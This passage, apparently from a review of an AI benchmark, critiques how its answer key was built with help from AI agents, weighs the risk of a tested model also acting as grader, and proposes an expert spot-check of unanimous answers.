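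The agents were useful as reviewers, since a model can easily notice a slip in a long calculation. But nobody rechecked the unanimous answers. If the expert and the agents all misunderstood a column of figures in the same way, the mistake is in the key. A tested model that makes the same mistake gets a point and a better model that avoids it doesn't, so the test underestimates the best models and favours those that make the same mistakes as the agents that helped write the key.

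GLM-5, one of the eight language models in the test, also graded all the answers. It ranked only sixth, with 33% of its answers correct, and comparing a final answer with a key leaves little room for favouritism. The risk would be greater if it had graded essays, where it might prefer its own style.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues could limit the circularity by having another expert answer a random sample of the unanimous questions without seeing the earlier answers. If 10% of the unanimous answers were wrong, a careful expert checking fifty questions would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. They say an expert may need more than an hour per question, so this check could take over a week of work.
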